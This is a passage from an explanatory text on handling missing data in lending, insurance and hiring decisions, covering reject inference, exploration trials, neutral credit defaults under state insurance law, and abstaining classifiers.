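Counting every refused applicant as a defaulter was the worst method, much worse than leaving them out, because many of the people Monedo refused would have repaid. The best method, which Kozodoi and colleagues designed themselves, improved the AUC by only 0.018 over leaving the refused applicants out. They conclude that reject inference has modest potential to improve a scorecard.

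They found a larger benefit in using data on refused applicants to predict how well a scorecard will perform. In one of their simulations, a lender that tested its model only on approved borrowers would have expected about 1.4 percent of its new loans to go bad, but about 21 percent did.

Few lenders have approved loans at random, and without such loans an analyst can't check guesses about whether refused applicants would have defaulted. Suppose 100 applicants have identical records. The lender approves 40 of them, and 4 default. If the lender chose the 40 arbitrarily, about 6 of the 60 it refused would also have defaulted. But if its staff refused people because of warning signs they didn't record, perhaps 20 of the 60 would have. Either way, the data are the same 40 outcomes and 60 blanks, so no statistical test on them can distinguish the two cases.

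Repeated retraining can hide a bad guess. If a model predicts default for a refused group and its predictions become labels for the next model, the next model learns to make the same prediction. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, found that accuracy falls slightly when lenders train models on borrowers who passed earlier selection. Their later paper, *The Illusion of Improvement* (2026), tests reject inference over repeated retraining, and Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reports that paper's finding that accuracy can rise while recall, the share of target cases that a model catches, collapses. If 5 percent of borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for everyone is right 95 percent of the time but catches no defaulters.

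### Looking for a check in 9,780 German applications

One way to learn about refused applicants without lending to them is to use a *shadow variable*, a recorded fact that predicts repayment but did not influence approval among applicants who were otherwise alike. Suppose people who have recently moved house default more often, and the lender did not consider this when approving loans. If the records show that recent movers are unusually common among refused applicants, this suggests that the lender identified many applicants who would have defaulted in some other way.

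Bücker looked for such a variable in 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 of them and later recorded 169 defaults. Bücker and others had analysed the same data in 2013, using the number of months at the current address because it had almost no relation to acceptance. The reanalysis found that the number of months had almost no relation to repayment either. It scored 0.33 on a test where Bücker required at least 10.

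Four of the 13 characteristics in the bank's scorecard had no detectable influence on acceptance, but none of the four scored above 3 on the test for predicting repayment. Only the credit bureau score passed, at 16.8, but the bank had relied on it heavily to decide whom to accept. Bücker got the same result with more than 1.8 million applications to Lending Club from 2014.

A lender that builds a scorecard to predict default will use any fact that helps, so a fact that predicts default will also have influenced who got a loan. Bücker proves that under these conditions no fact can predict default without having influenced that decision. An exception is a pattern that the scorecard could not represent, such as a risk that is high at both ends of a range when the scorecard allows only a straight line.

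The German data are therefore weak evidence of how good the bank was at refusing the right people. Bücker's best estimate is that the odds of acceptance were 939 times as high for a good risk as for a bad risk with the same recorded facts. The 95 percent range runs from about 1.6 times to about 630,000 times, and Bücker does not guarantee that even this range is wide enough. A bank most needs to learn about applicants who are new customers, but this bank had accepted only 6.5 percent of them, about 250 people.

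An analyst can draw some conclusions by assuming a limit on how much the bank knew beyond its records. Bücker tried this for the bank's 5,908 applications from existing customers. One assumption was that a good risk was at most 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as a bad risk with the same recorded facts. Under that assumption, only one of the nine scorecard weights that looked statistically significant among approved borrowers kept a definite sign, the weight for the lowest class of bureau score.

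### What a trial is worth

If the records can't show how risky some applicants are, the lender can make some loans to find out. Computer scientists study this choice as a *bandit problem*, named after the slot machines called one-armed bandits, whose payouts a gambler can discover only by playing. *Profitable Bandits* (2018) describes the lender's choice between *exploitation*, which means treating each applicant according to the current estimate of risk, and *exploration*, which means using some applicants to improve that estimate. A lender that only exploits is called *greedy*.

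Suppose a lender earns 100 dollars on a repaid loan and loses 900 on a default, so it breaks even at a default rate of 10 percent. It has never lent to immigrants without a credit file. It thinks there is a 40 percent chance that 8 percent of them would default and a 60 percent chance that 14.67 percent would.

| True default rate | Probability | Result per loan | Result of a 200-loan trial |
|---|---|---|---|
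| 8% | 0.4 | +20 | +4,000 |
| 14.67% | 0.6 | −46.67 | −9,333 |
| Average | | −20 | −4,000 |

A greedy lender expects to lose 20 dollars a loan, so it refuses the whole group every year. A lender that runs the trial expects to lose 4,000 dollars on it. But if the rate turns out to be 8 percent and 5,000 people from the group apply each year, it can then earn 100,000 dollars a year. If the rate is 14.67 percent, it stops lending to the group.

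Uncertainty about the group's default rate makes the trial more worthwhile because the lender can act on the result. If the lender already knew that the rate was exactly 12 percent, the expected loss per loan would still be 20 dollars, but a trial would cost 4,000 dollars and the lender would learn nothing from it. The trial is worth paying for only because the true rate might be below 10 percent.

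### Upper confidence bounds

A lender with many groups, or with applicants who don't fall into neat groups, needs a general rule for choosing whom to try. One family of rules ranks each applicant by an optimistic estimate, the *upper confidence bound* (UCB):

$$\text{score}(x) = \hat{p}(x) + \alpha\,B(x).$$

Here $\hat{p}(x)$ is the estimated probability of a good outcome for a person with facts $x$, $B(x)$ measures how uncertain that estimate is, and $\alpha$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. The second term is called an *exploration bonus*. If two applicants have the same estimated chance of repaying, the rule favors the one the lender knows less about.

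For a single group with $n$ past loans, $B$ can be the standard error, $\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$. Suppose 6 of a group's 50 past loans defaulted, or 12 percent. With $\alpha = 1.96$, the bonus is 9 percentage points, so the optimistic default rate is 3 percent and the lender makes more loans to the group. If 600 of 5,000 loans had defaulted, the bonus would be 0.9 points and the optimistic rate 11.1 percent, so the lender would refuse. Because the bonus shrinks as outcomes come in, it can't keep a group with too many defaults approved indefinitely.

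If the observed default rate stayed at 12 percent, though, this lender would make about 1,000 loans and lose about 20,000 dollars before stopping. *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) reports a similar weakness in one optimistic method for bank loans, which accepts too many bad applicants early on. The bonus should affect only the decision about whom to try. A lender that set the interest rate as if the default rate were really 3 percent would charge too little.

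Choosing cases for their uncertainty alone, ignoring how good they might be, can waste effort. Mohammadi and colleagues' CV tool had a button that suggested which CV to label next, and at first it chose the one closest to the line between relevant and irrelevant. In simulations with 120 labels, only about 22 of the CVs it chose were relevant, compared with about 60 when the tool picked at random. A committee following those suggestions had to read 82 percent of the pile to find 95 percent of the relevant candidates, but only 65 percent if it used the tool's first ranking without labelling any CVs.

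### *Hiring as Exploration*

The best-known test of exploration bonuses on decisions about people comes from hiring. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) used 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between 2016 and 2019. The company's recruiters rejected about 95 percent of applicants based on their résumés, and the company hired about 10 percent of those it interviewed. It learned whether an applicant was good enough to hire only if a recruiter had granted an interview.

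Li and colleagues trained two algorithms on the people interviewed in 2016 and 2017. The first, a greedy algorithm, chose the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired. The second added an exploration bonus to that estimate, which was larger for applicants whose education, work history and other characteristics were unusual among past interviewees. Each algorithm then chose whom to interview from 39,947 later applicants, filling the same number of interview places as the recruiters had and retraining after every 100 applications.

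| Who chose | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Share hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Greedy algorithm | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Algorithm with exploration bonus | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

Both algorithms chose people who were more likely to be hired. The greedy one more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic candidates, while the exploring one more than doubled it. Because the number of interviews was fixed, other applicants lost places under the exploring algorithm, and the Asian share fell from 57 to 43 percent. Both algorithms had access to applicants' race and gender, but a version of the exploring one without that information still chose more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did.

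The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates, because many of the people they chose never had an interview. Li and colleagues inferred those outcomes from interviewed applicants with similar records, which requires much the same assumption as reject inference. They had better grounds for it than most lenders do, because the recruiters saw little that the researchers didn't. The company had also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones, so the recruiters don't seem to have been acting on useful hidden information. Among applicants who had interviews, the company hired 17 percent of those ranked in the top half only by the exploring algorithm, compared with 6 percent of those ranked there only by a model of the recruiters' choices.

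The results show that an exploring algorithm could do better than these recruiters, but not that exploring was better for the company than being greedy, since the greedy algorithm's estimated hiring rate was 5 points higher over the 16 months. The benefits of learning may take longer to appear. The exploring algorithm could also learn only from applicants the recruiters had interviewed, so if it chose 50 theatre graduates and only 5 of them had been interviewed, it got 5 outcomes. When Li and colleagues simulated changes in applicants' quality, exploring algorithms picked up the changes more effectively. Being hired is also the company's own judgment of quality, which may be biased, and the researchers had job performance data for only a few people.

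### A field trial in Nigeria

A Nigerian phone-based lender went further and approved some applicants whatever their credit score. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial run with the lender that covered 46,937 new applicants between August 2019 and February 2020. The lender automatically approved half of them unless the application raised a fraud warning, and approved the others only if they reached the usual score. It also set each approved person's first loan limit at random, between about 3 and 36 US dollars.

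The researchers surveyed 1,618 of the applicants about three months later. Among those with low scores, automatic approval increased borrowing from the lender by about 30 dollars. It also raised subjective well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, mostly because people reported fewer symptoms of depression. The researchers found no significant effect on income, spending or the ability to cope with shocks, and they could rule out large effects. Larger first loans made no significant difference to well-being.

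Interest on these loans was 15 to 22 percent a month. In the surveyed sample, which included people with good scores, 7 percent of loans ended in default and 23 percent of borrowers defaulted at least once. The trial measured effects on borrowers rather than the lender's profit, so it doesn't show whether lending to people with low scores was profitable. It also covered only a few months, and the people who agreed to a phone survey may differ from the rest. Still, it provides direct evidence about people whom the lender would have refused, and it showed no sign of serious short-term harm.

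### Who pays for a failed trial

The lender's calculation leaves out the harm to borrowers. In the 200-loan example, the expected number of defaults is about 24, or about 29 if the group's true default rate is the higher one. The lender loses 900 dollars on each default and can write it off, but the borrower may face debt collectors and a damaged credit record for years, and didn't volunteer to be part of an experiment. The hiring results don't resolve this objection, because an exploratory interview that ends in rejection takes only an afternoon of the candidate's time.

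Refusing everyone also harms people. If the true default rate is 8 percent, a greedy lender turns away 4,600 people a year who would have repaid. But this doesn't entitle a lender to make borrowers who default bear the cost of learning that rate. It could tell applicants that the loan is part of a trial, charge no late fees, and write off defaults without sending them to collectors. The lender would then bear more of the cost of information it expects to profit from.

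Competitors can weaken the lender's reason to run the trial. Borrowers who repay acquire a credit file, and other lenders can then see that people like them are good customers. Allowing for the chance of a misleading result, the trial in the example has an expected benefit of about 30,000 dollars in the first year. If eight lenders end up sharing the group equally, the lender that ran the trial can expect about 3,800 dollars, less than the 4,000 it spent. It might still gain in later years, but each lender would do better to wait for another to go first. A public subsidy for first loans, or a trial that several lenders pay for together, would reduce this problem.

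A small trial can also lead to the wrong decision. With 200 loans, the best rule in the example is to keep lending if 20 or fewer default. A group with a true default rate of 8 percent will fail this test about 12 percent of the time, and a group with a rate of 14.67 percent will pass it about 3 percent of the time. With only 20 loans, a lender that continued after two or fewer defaults would accept the group with the higher rate 42 percent of the time. The lender's expected loss over the next year's 5,000 loans would be about $27,000, so it would have done better to run no trial.

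These figures assume that borrowers default independently. If a local hospital closes during the trial, many technicians may miss payments at once, and the 200 loans will then provide much less information than 200 independent ones would. The lender also has to choose people from the group at random. If it lends to the 200 with the highest incomes, it will learn only about them.

### Small first loans and borrowing from similar groups

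A lender can learn at lower cost by starting with small loans. If the loans in the example were a tenth of the size, a 200-loan trial would cost about 400 dollars instead of 4,000, not counting the cost of processing each loan, which would stay the same. Borrowers who couldn't repay would also owe less. The Nigerian lender worked this way, offering larger loans to people who repaid the first one. But someone may repay a 10-dollar loan because they want a bigger one next, so a good record on small loans may overstate how reliably people will repay large ones.

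The lender can also make better use of the outcomes it has. *Shrinkage* pulls a group's estimated default rate toward the average for similar groups, and pulls harder when the group has few loans. If $d$ of the group's $n$ loans defaulted and similar groups default at an average rate of $m$, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{d + k\,m}{n + k}.$$

The average counts for as much as evidence from $k$ loans. The number $k$ should be large if similar groups have nearly the same default rates and small if those rates vary a lot.

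This can solve the problem at the start of the section, where the lender refused a group for ever after two defaults in ten loans. Suppose similar groups default at 8 percent on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, which gives a $k$ of about 90. The estimate is then $(2 + 7.2)/100$, or 9.2 percent instead of 20. That is below the 10 percent threshold, so the lender keeps lending to the group and collects more outcomes. If 200 of 1,000 loans had defaulted, the estimate would be 19 percent, because the group's own record would outweigh the average.

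The result depends on which groups the lender treats as similar. The technician could count as a recent immigrant, a salaried hospital worker or a person opening a first account, and each comparison could give a different average. The averages come from people the lender approved, so selective labels can distort them too. For a group with no loans, $n$ and $d$ are zero and the estimate is $m$, so it depends entirely on the choice of comparison until the lender makes its first loan to that group.

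## Applying a neutral default

An insurer or lender with no outcome data on people like the technician still has to respond to their applications. It can choose a neutral default in advance. But treating missing data neutrally requires comparing the applicant with other people, and several reasonable comparisons give different results.

### What "neutral" can mean

Suppose the technician wants car insurance. Most American insurers base premiums partly on an *insurance score*, a number calculated from credit records to predict claims. The NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, cites a FICO estimate that about 95 percent of car insurers use these scores where the law allows. In this simplified example, one insurer has a base premium of 1,000 dollars for customers of every age and multiplies it by a factor for the customer's credit tier.

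| Credit tier | Share of customers with a file | Factor | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 30% | 0.7 | 700 |
| Good | 30% | 0.9 | 900 |
| Fair | 30% | 1.2 | 1,200 |
| Poor | 10% | 1.6 | 1,600 |

Assume that each premium equals the average cost of claims in its tier. The technician has no file and so no tier.

The *population average* of the factor is 1.00, which gives the technician a premium of 1,000 dollars. If people without files cost the same as everyone else on average, the insurer's income still covers its claims.

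The *median* factor is 0.9, which gives a premium of 900 dollars. The insurer would then lose an average of 100 dollars per customer without a file, even if these customers cost the same as the overall average, because expensive customers pull the average above the median. Yang and colleagues used a median for blank occupations in JevRisk, but that system only had to rank applicants, not cover claims.

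The insurer could also use the *average for people alike in other respects*. Suppose the technician is 24 and customers of that age have an average factor of 1.14, which gives a premium of 1,140. A Washington State study cited in the Louisiana Department of Insurance's *Report on Insurers' Practice of Credit Scoring* (2012) found that older drivers did have higher credit scores on average and were less likely to lack a score.

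*Leaving the factor out* can mean skipping the multiplication, so that the technician pays the base premium. It can also mean building a second set of prices from the same claims without using credit at all. If $x$ stands for the other facts about a customer, $b(x)$ for the premium before credit and $f(c)$ for the factor of credit tier $c$, those prices would be

$$E[\text{cost} \mid x] = b(x) \times E[f(c) \mid x].$$

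At age 24, this is again 1,140 dollars. Young customers are more often in the costly tiers, so when the insurer drops credit from its calculations, the estimated effect of being young grows.

Under the strictest definition, a neutral default assigns the missing file a likelihood ratio of 1, regardless of the data. The insurer therefore keeps the estimate it had before looking for the file, which is the average for otherwise similar people. A 24-year-old who pays an extra 140 dollars because of other young people's credit records may not consider this neutral. Using the population average avoids this problem but ignores the applicant's age, which the insurer knows.

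The neutral value also depends on the scale used for averaging. Scorecards add up points that act on the logarithm of the odds, and averaging the logarithms of the four factors gives a neutral factor of 0.96 instead of 1.00. Zero points is also not always in the middle of the range of weights. On the scorecard from the first section that fixes "NO INFORMATION" at zero, zero is close to one end.

A neutral estimate can still lead a lender to refuse an applicant. An insurer can charge the technician a mid-range price, but a lender that approves only the safest 40 percent of applicants will refuse everyone whose risk it estimates at the median. To make the outcome neutral as well, the lender could rank applicants without files separately, using the other information it has about them, and approve the safest 40 percent of that group.

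### The insurance model act

The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an association of state lawmakers, drafts model acts that states can copy into law. NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance* (2002) covers car, home and similar policies for individuals. It bars an insurer from considering "an absence of credit information or an inability to calculate an insurance score" unless the insurer does one of the following:

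- It treats the customer in a way that the state's insurance commissioner has approved, after presenting information that the absence relates to risk.
- It treats the customer as having neutral credit information, "as defined by the insurer".
- It leaves credit out and uses only its other criteria.

The wording covers people with thin files as well as those with no file. Lenders face no such rule.

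Both NCOIL committees responsible for the act readopted it on November 15, 2025. NCOIL's *Property & Casualty Insurance Committee Draft Minutes* (2026) record no comments on the act since July and no amendments to it, though some members voted against readoption.

Insurance Journal (2004) reported that 16 states had adopted some form of the act. By 2012, NCOIL's own count was 28, according to the Louisiana Department of Insurance. North Dakota was the first state to base a law entirely on the model, according to Insurance Journal's *N.D. Enacts NCOIL Insurance Scoring Model; Kan. Bill Sent To Governor* (2003). Its statute, as shown on the legal research site Counsel Stack, repeats the three options almost word for word.

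Other states have changed the rule or gone further. The table draws on NAIC's *Use of Credit Reports/Scoring in Underwriting* (2025), a state-by-state summary.

| State | Rule |
|---|---|
| South Carolina | An insurer may count missing credit only after giving the regulator satisfactory evidence that it relates to risk |
| Illinois | An insurer that counts missing credit must certify that claims data justify the treatment |
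| Indiana, Oklahoma, Vermont | An insurer may not count missing credit against the customer |
| Maryland | Home insurers may not use credit at all; car insurers may use it only to price new policies, and may not consider its absence |
| Hawaii, Massachusetts, Michigan | Car insurers may not base rates on credit |

The summary doesn't establish how many states completely ban considering missing credit. Its entry for Illinois lists such a ban and then describes the exception, and equally short entries for other states may omit exceptions.

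Some state bills dropped the option of presenting evidence. Insurance Journal described a Kansas bill that did so in 2003 over insurers' objections, and another, SB 2257, the following year. New Jersey and Texas also use a neutral default for records that exist but have become misleading. When a divorce, serious illness or similar event has damaged someone's credit, insurers there must either use only the unaffected information or assign a neutral score.

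Oklahoma and Vermont bar insurers from counting missing credit "negatively", which is not strictly neutral because insurers could still give a discount to people without files. A ban on using credit shifts far more money between customers than a neutral default does. In the example, it would raise the best tier's premium from $700 to $1,000 and cut the poor tier's from $1,600 to $1,000. Insurance Journal's *Model Credit Bill Scores Big* (2003) quotes a complaint that consumers with good credit were paying more in Maryland for this reason. It adds that many insurers thought the model act's limits on missing scores were unrealistic but accepted them because they feared other states would copy Maryland.

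### Objections from consumer advocates

In its *Review of NCOIL Insurance Scoring Model* (2009), the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, considers all three options worthless. It also objects that at least seven of the 25 legislators who voted on the act in 2002 worked in the insurance industry.

Its main objection to the neutral option is that the act doesn't define "neutral", so an insurer can raise its base rate and then offer discounts for good credit. The insurer in the example could set its base premium at 1,600 dollars and give the best, good and fair tiers discounts of 56, 44 and 25 percent. Everyone with a file would pay the same as before. But if the insurer left credit out of the technician's premium, the technician would pay 1,600 dollars, the same as someone in the poor tier. Defining "neutral" as "no discount" would have the same effect.

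This also makes figures on who gains from credit scoring hard to interpret. A 2010 Arkansas report, summarised by the Louisiana Department of Insurance, found that credit lowered premiums for 39 percent of consumers and raised them for 12 percent. In the example, raising the base premium from 1,000 to 1,600 dollars increases the share of customers with files who pay less than the base from 60 to 90 percent, without changing anyone's bill.

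A more precise law could close this gap by defining the neutral premium as the average that customers with credit files pay for otherwise identical cover, which is 1,000 dollars under both price lists. A regulator would need only the factors and the number of customers in each tier to check it. Customers couldn't check it themselves, because the model act treats credit-related filings as trade secrets.

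The Center also argues that regulators have no independent data to verify an insurer's evidence. An insurer might show that people with thin files have a higher *loss ratio*, meaning their claims use up a larger share of their premiums, but the cause could be another factor that the insurer priced badly. The job-tenure example showed how such a comparison can mislead. The Center therefore wants insurers to analyse credit together with every other factor in their prices, and to report data on each policy and claim.

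Small insurers may not have enough data to show whether customers without files make more claims than other drivers. Suppose an insurer has 500 customers without files, and about 5 drivers in 100 make a claim each year. It expects 25 claims, but chance alone will often move that number by 5, or 20 percent, so it couldn't detect an excess of 10 percent. With 8,000 such customers, it would expect 400 claims, and the same excess would be just large enough to detect.

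### Who pays for neutrality

Suppose the evidence is good and people without files really do cost 10 percent more than average, or 1,100 dollars each. They are 5 percent of all customers, and the insurer charges them the neutral premium of 1,000. It is then 100 dollars short on each of them. If $B$ is the base premium, $q$ the share of customers without files, $r$ their true factor and $n$ the neutral one, the shortfall per policy across all customers is

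$$B \times q \times (r - n) = 1{,}000 \times 0.05 \times (1.10 - 1.00) = 5 \text{ dollars}.$$

The insurer can either charge the technician 100 dollars more or charge everyone about 5 dollars more. The 5 dollars is a small price for not penalising people for a gap they didn't cause. If the insurer used the median factor of 0.9 as the neutral value, the cost would double to 10 dollars a policy. The cost also rises with the share of people who have no credit score. About 12.5 percent of American adults had none in 2020, and at that share the same difference in claims would cost 12.50 dollars a policy.

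An insurer that adopts a neutral default alone may not be able to keep it. Suppose it charges everyone without a file 1,005 dollars while its rivals charge them 1,100. People without files will switch to the neutral insurer, and if they make up 20 percent of its customers, the extra cost of covering them rises to 20 dollars a policy. Customers with files can then save money by moving to a rival, which raises the cost for those who stay. A law that binds every insurer in the state prevents this.

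Insurers could still avoid these customers in other ways, such as refusing to let them pay in instalments. The Center for Economic Justice asked for a ban on using credit scores to decide who can pay this way, since many people can't pay a whole premium at once.

### When people can choose to be missing

A customer in the poor tier has a true factor of 1.6 and pays 1,600 dollars a year. With no file, the same customer would pay the neutral premium of 1,000 dollars, so hiding the file saves 600 dollars. This reverses the unravelling argument for customers in the poor tier, because they now gain by staying silent. Customers in the best tier still want the insurer to see their records.

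Suppose the insurer has 1,000 customers, of whom 50 really have no file and 95 are in the poor tier. The 50 cause a shortfall of 5,000 dollars. If only nine of the 95 hide their files, they add 5,400 dollars, which more than doubles the shortfall. If all 95 do, they add 57,000 dollars, or 57 dollars a policy. If the 285 customers in the fair tier also hid their files, they would save 200 dollars each and add another 57 dollars a policy.

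A neutral default is therefore safe only where people can't choose to withhold their data or where the insurer can detect that they have. People could withhold their credit data with a *security freeze*, which blocks access to a credit file and mainly protects against identity theft. The NAIC summary lists more than twenty states where insurers can see a file despite a freeze, so consumers there don't get a neutral premium by freezing their files.

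Other methods are harder to block. A customer could give a wrong former address so that the bureau's search finds nothing, or put the policy in the name of a spouse who has no file. The insurer can search again for a sample of customers whose files it couldn't find. If it catches one in five of those who lied, a customer in the poor tier who lies has a four-in-five chance of saving 600 dollars, worth 480 on average. A penalty of more than 2,400 dollars on top of the correct premium would outweigh that gain. But the bureau's own mistake can also make a search fail, so the insurer would need evidence of a lie before imposing the penalty.

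An insurer may need different defaults for different fields. Customers have little control over whether a bureau holds a file on them, but they can choose whether to answer a question such as "How many accidents have you had in the past three years?" If a blank answer counted as an average record, customers with worse records would have a reason to leave it blank.

A neutral default should also end when the missing value becomes available. Under the model act, a customer can ask once a year, at renewal, for a new calculation based on a current credit report. Washington goes further by requiring that insurers, when they update a score, include customers whose files they previously failed to find or score.

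### Defaults that stop and defaults that allow

In some systems a neutral value would be dangerous. Many factory presses have a row of light beams in front of them, and the press stops when a hand breaks a beam. Past readings show the beams clear 99.9 percent of the time, so if the sensor failed, a controller that filled in the most typical reading would record "clear" and keep the press running with no protection. Engineers instead design the press to stop whenever the signal disappears.

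The choice depends on the cost of each error. Let $q$ be the chance of danger when the reading is missing, $D$ the harm from continuing when there is danger, and $S$ the cost of stopping when there is none. Stopping is better if

$$q \times D > (1-q) \times S.$$

If the chance that a hand is in the press is 1 in 1,000, an injury is valued at $1 million and a stoppage costs $200, the expected harm from continuing is $1,000 and the expected cost of stopping is just under $200. The press should therefore stop, even though there is almost certainly no hand in it.

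But stopping is not always safe. An electric lock on a fire exit should open when the power fails, because trapping people in a fire is worse than letting in an intruder.

The formula adds up harms regardless of who suffers them. A factory that keeps the press running saves itself money by risking a worker's hand, whereas an insurer that undercharges the technician spreads a loss of a few dollars over many customers. It also matters that a serious injury can't be reversed, while an insurer can correct a premium at renewal. A default that favours the person is riskier when that person controls the missing fact.

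| Missing fact | Error to avoid | Can anyone undo it? | Who controls the fact? | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The technician's credit file | Overcharging someone for a gap they didn't cause | Yes, at renewal | The credit bureau and past lenders | Neutral premium |
| A credit file that a customer hides | Making other customers pay for a known bad risk | Partly, if the insurer finds out | The customer | No neutral premium until the insurer sees the file |
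| The reading from a press's sensor | Injuring a worker | No | The factory | Stop |
| Power for a fire exit's lock | Trapping people inside | No | Nobody, during a fire | Unlock |
| A benefit claimant's reply | Taking money from someone who needs it | Only partly, and often years later | The claimant, if the question arrived | Keep paying while the agency checks |

Michigan's MiDAS system treated a claimant's failure to respond as fraud instead of applying a neutral default. Paying claimants for a few more weeks could have cost the state some money that it might not recover, but the system's default made people who had lost their jobs bear the consequences of its errors.

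These considerations can conflict. If the technician asks for a 30,000-dollar car loan instead of insurance, the lender bears most of the loss from non-payment and can't easily recover the money, which favours caution. But a wrongful refusal would harm the technician, who doesn't control the missing file. The lender can use a neutral estimate of the technician's risk and still start with a smaller loan.

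## Abstaining when the model does not know enough

A neutral default still leads to an automatic decision. If the estimate behind that decision is too unreliable, the lender's system can abstain and leave the technician's application for someone to review. The usual rules for when to abstain depend on how likely the decision is to be right. They work well for close calls but poorly for applicants the system has little data about.

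### Chow's rule

Let $c$ be the cost of a wrong decision, $d$ the cost of abstaining and $p$ the probability that the system's best available decision is right. A right decision costs nothing. Deciding then has an expected cost of $(1-p)c$, so it is at least as good as abstaining if

$$(1-p)\,c \le d, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p \ge 1 - \frac{d}{c}.$$

Under Chow's rule, if an error is four times as bad as an abstention, the system should decide only when it has at least a 75 percent chance of being right. With two possible decisions, the better one is always at least 50 percent likely to be right, so abstaining is never worthwhile if it is more than half as bad as an error. The system only has to determine whether the probability is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of an 80 percent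 threshold, where it makes no difference whether the probability is above 88 or above 96 percent.

A lender's two possible errors have different costs, so it needs two thresholds. Suppose again that a default costs 10,000 dollars and refusing a good borrower loses 1,000, and that sending an application for review costs 500. If $q$ is the probability of default, the expected cost is $10{,}000q$ for approving and $1{,}000(1-q)$ for refusing. The lender should therefore approve applicants when $q$ is below 5 percent, refuse them when it is above 50 percent and send the rest for review. The 500 dollars has to cover the reviewer's mistakes as well as the reviewer's time, but it doesn't include any loss the delay causes the applicant.

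Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are *calibrated*, which means that decisions given an 80 percent chance of being right are right 80 percent of the time. If only 70 percent of them are right, a system with a 75 percent threshold will decide these cases when it should abstain. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, warns that the rule isn't appropriate when a model has estimated the probabilities from data, as a credit model does. It recommends choosing the threshold by measuring the model's errors at each possible setting.

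### Trading automation for accuracy

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the trade-off between how many cases a system decides and how often those decisions are wrong in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010). In the first section's notation, $f$ is the *predictor* and $g$ is the *selection function*, which usually compares a confidence score with a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the automation rate and, if the score is reliable, the error rate on decided cases.

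*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) showed how to choose the confidence threshold for a target error rate. The method sorts cases with known answers by confidence, tries a threshold, and counts the errors above it. From that count, it calculates the highest plausible true error rate, then moves the threshold until that rate just meets the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and required the guarantee to hold with 99.9 percent probability.

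| Target error rate | Automation rate | Error rate on decided cases |
|---|---|---|
| No abstaining | 100% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |

The guarantee applies only to new cases from the same population as the ones used to set the threshold, and a small group provides little evidence that it holds for that group. A lender that has made 300 decisions above a fixed threshold without an error can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 1 percent. If only 30 of those decisions concerned immigrants, the limit for immigrants is about 9.5 percent.

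A lender can also fix the share of applications it decides automatically and accept whatever error rate results. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes this from fixing the error rate and automatically deciding as many cases as possible. If the applicants change, fixing the automated share keeps the number of reviews predictable but errors may rise, while fixing the error rate may make the review queue grow.

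How well either version works depends on how the confidence score ranks the cases. If a model is right about 90 percent of applicants, a perfect ranking would let it decide those 90 percent without a single error. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the shortfall from this ideal to five sources:

- outcomes that nobody could predict
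- a model too simple for the problem
- a poor ranking
- small samples
- practical imperfections, including changes in the population

They also show that the usual recalibration methods barely reduce the shortfall. Recalibration might change every 80 percent to 70 percent, but the applicants stay in the same order, so a system that abstains on the least confident fifth will abstain on the same people. Recalibration helps a lender that uses Chow's rule set the right threshold, but it can't change the technician's rank.

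*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent benefit of training language models to abstain comes largely from more accurate answers, not from better choices about when to abstain.

### Why confidence doesn't reveal a lack of data

A prediction can be uncertain because of randomness in the outcome (*aleatoric* uncertainty) or because the model has too little data (*epistemic* uncertainty). These are the standard terms, and *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses them. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

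Consider two applicants whose estimated chance of default is 20 percent. Ten thousand similar people have borrowed before the first applicant, and 2,000 of them defaulted. Hardly anyone like the second applicant has borrowed, and the true rate for that group is equally likely to be 5 or 35 percent. If $\theta$ is the unknown true rate, the variance of the outcome splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\bar\theta(1-\bar\theta)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{E[\theta(1-\theta)]}_{\text{randomness in the outcome}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}_{\text{lack of data}}.$$

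The total is 0.16 for both applicants. For the first, almost all of it is randomness, while for the second, 0.1375 is randomness and 0.0225 comes from lack of data. A confidence score calculated from the 20 percent alone is the same for both, and Chow's rule treats them identically.

A model can also be extremely confident about someone unlike anyone in its training data. For example, a logistic regression trained on salaried employees who earned between 2,000 and 8,000 dollars a month might give an employee who earned 4,000 a 10 percent chance of default, and multiply the odds of default by 0.74 for each extra 1,000 dollars. The fishing-season applicant from the first section reports last month's income of 30,000 dollars. The model extrapolates far beyond its training data and returns a default probability of about 1 in 22,000. Chow's rule approves the loan without abstaining, although this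 applicant may earn nothing for the next ten months.

A decision tree would group the same applicant with the highest-paid employees and return their default rate. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that a tree can't detect unfamiliar cases because it learns only what separates the outcomes, not which regions its training data cover.

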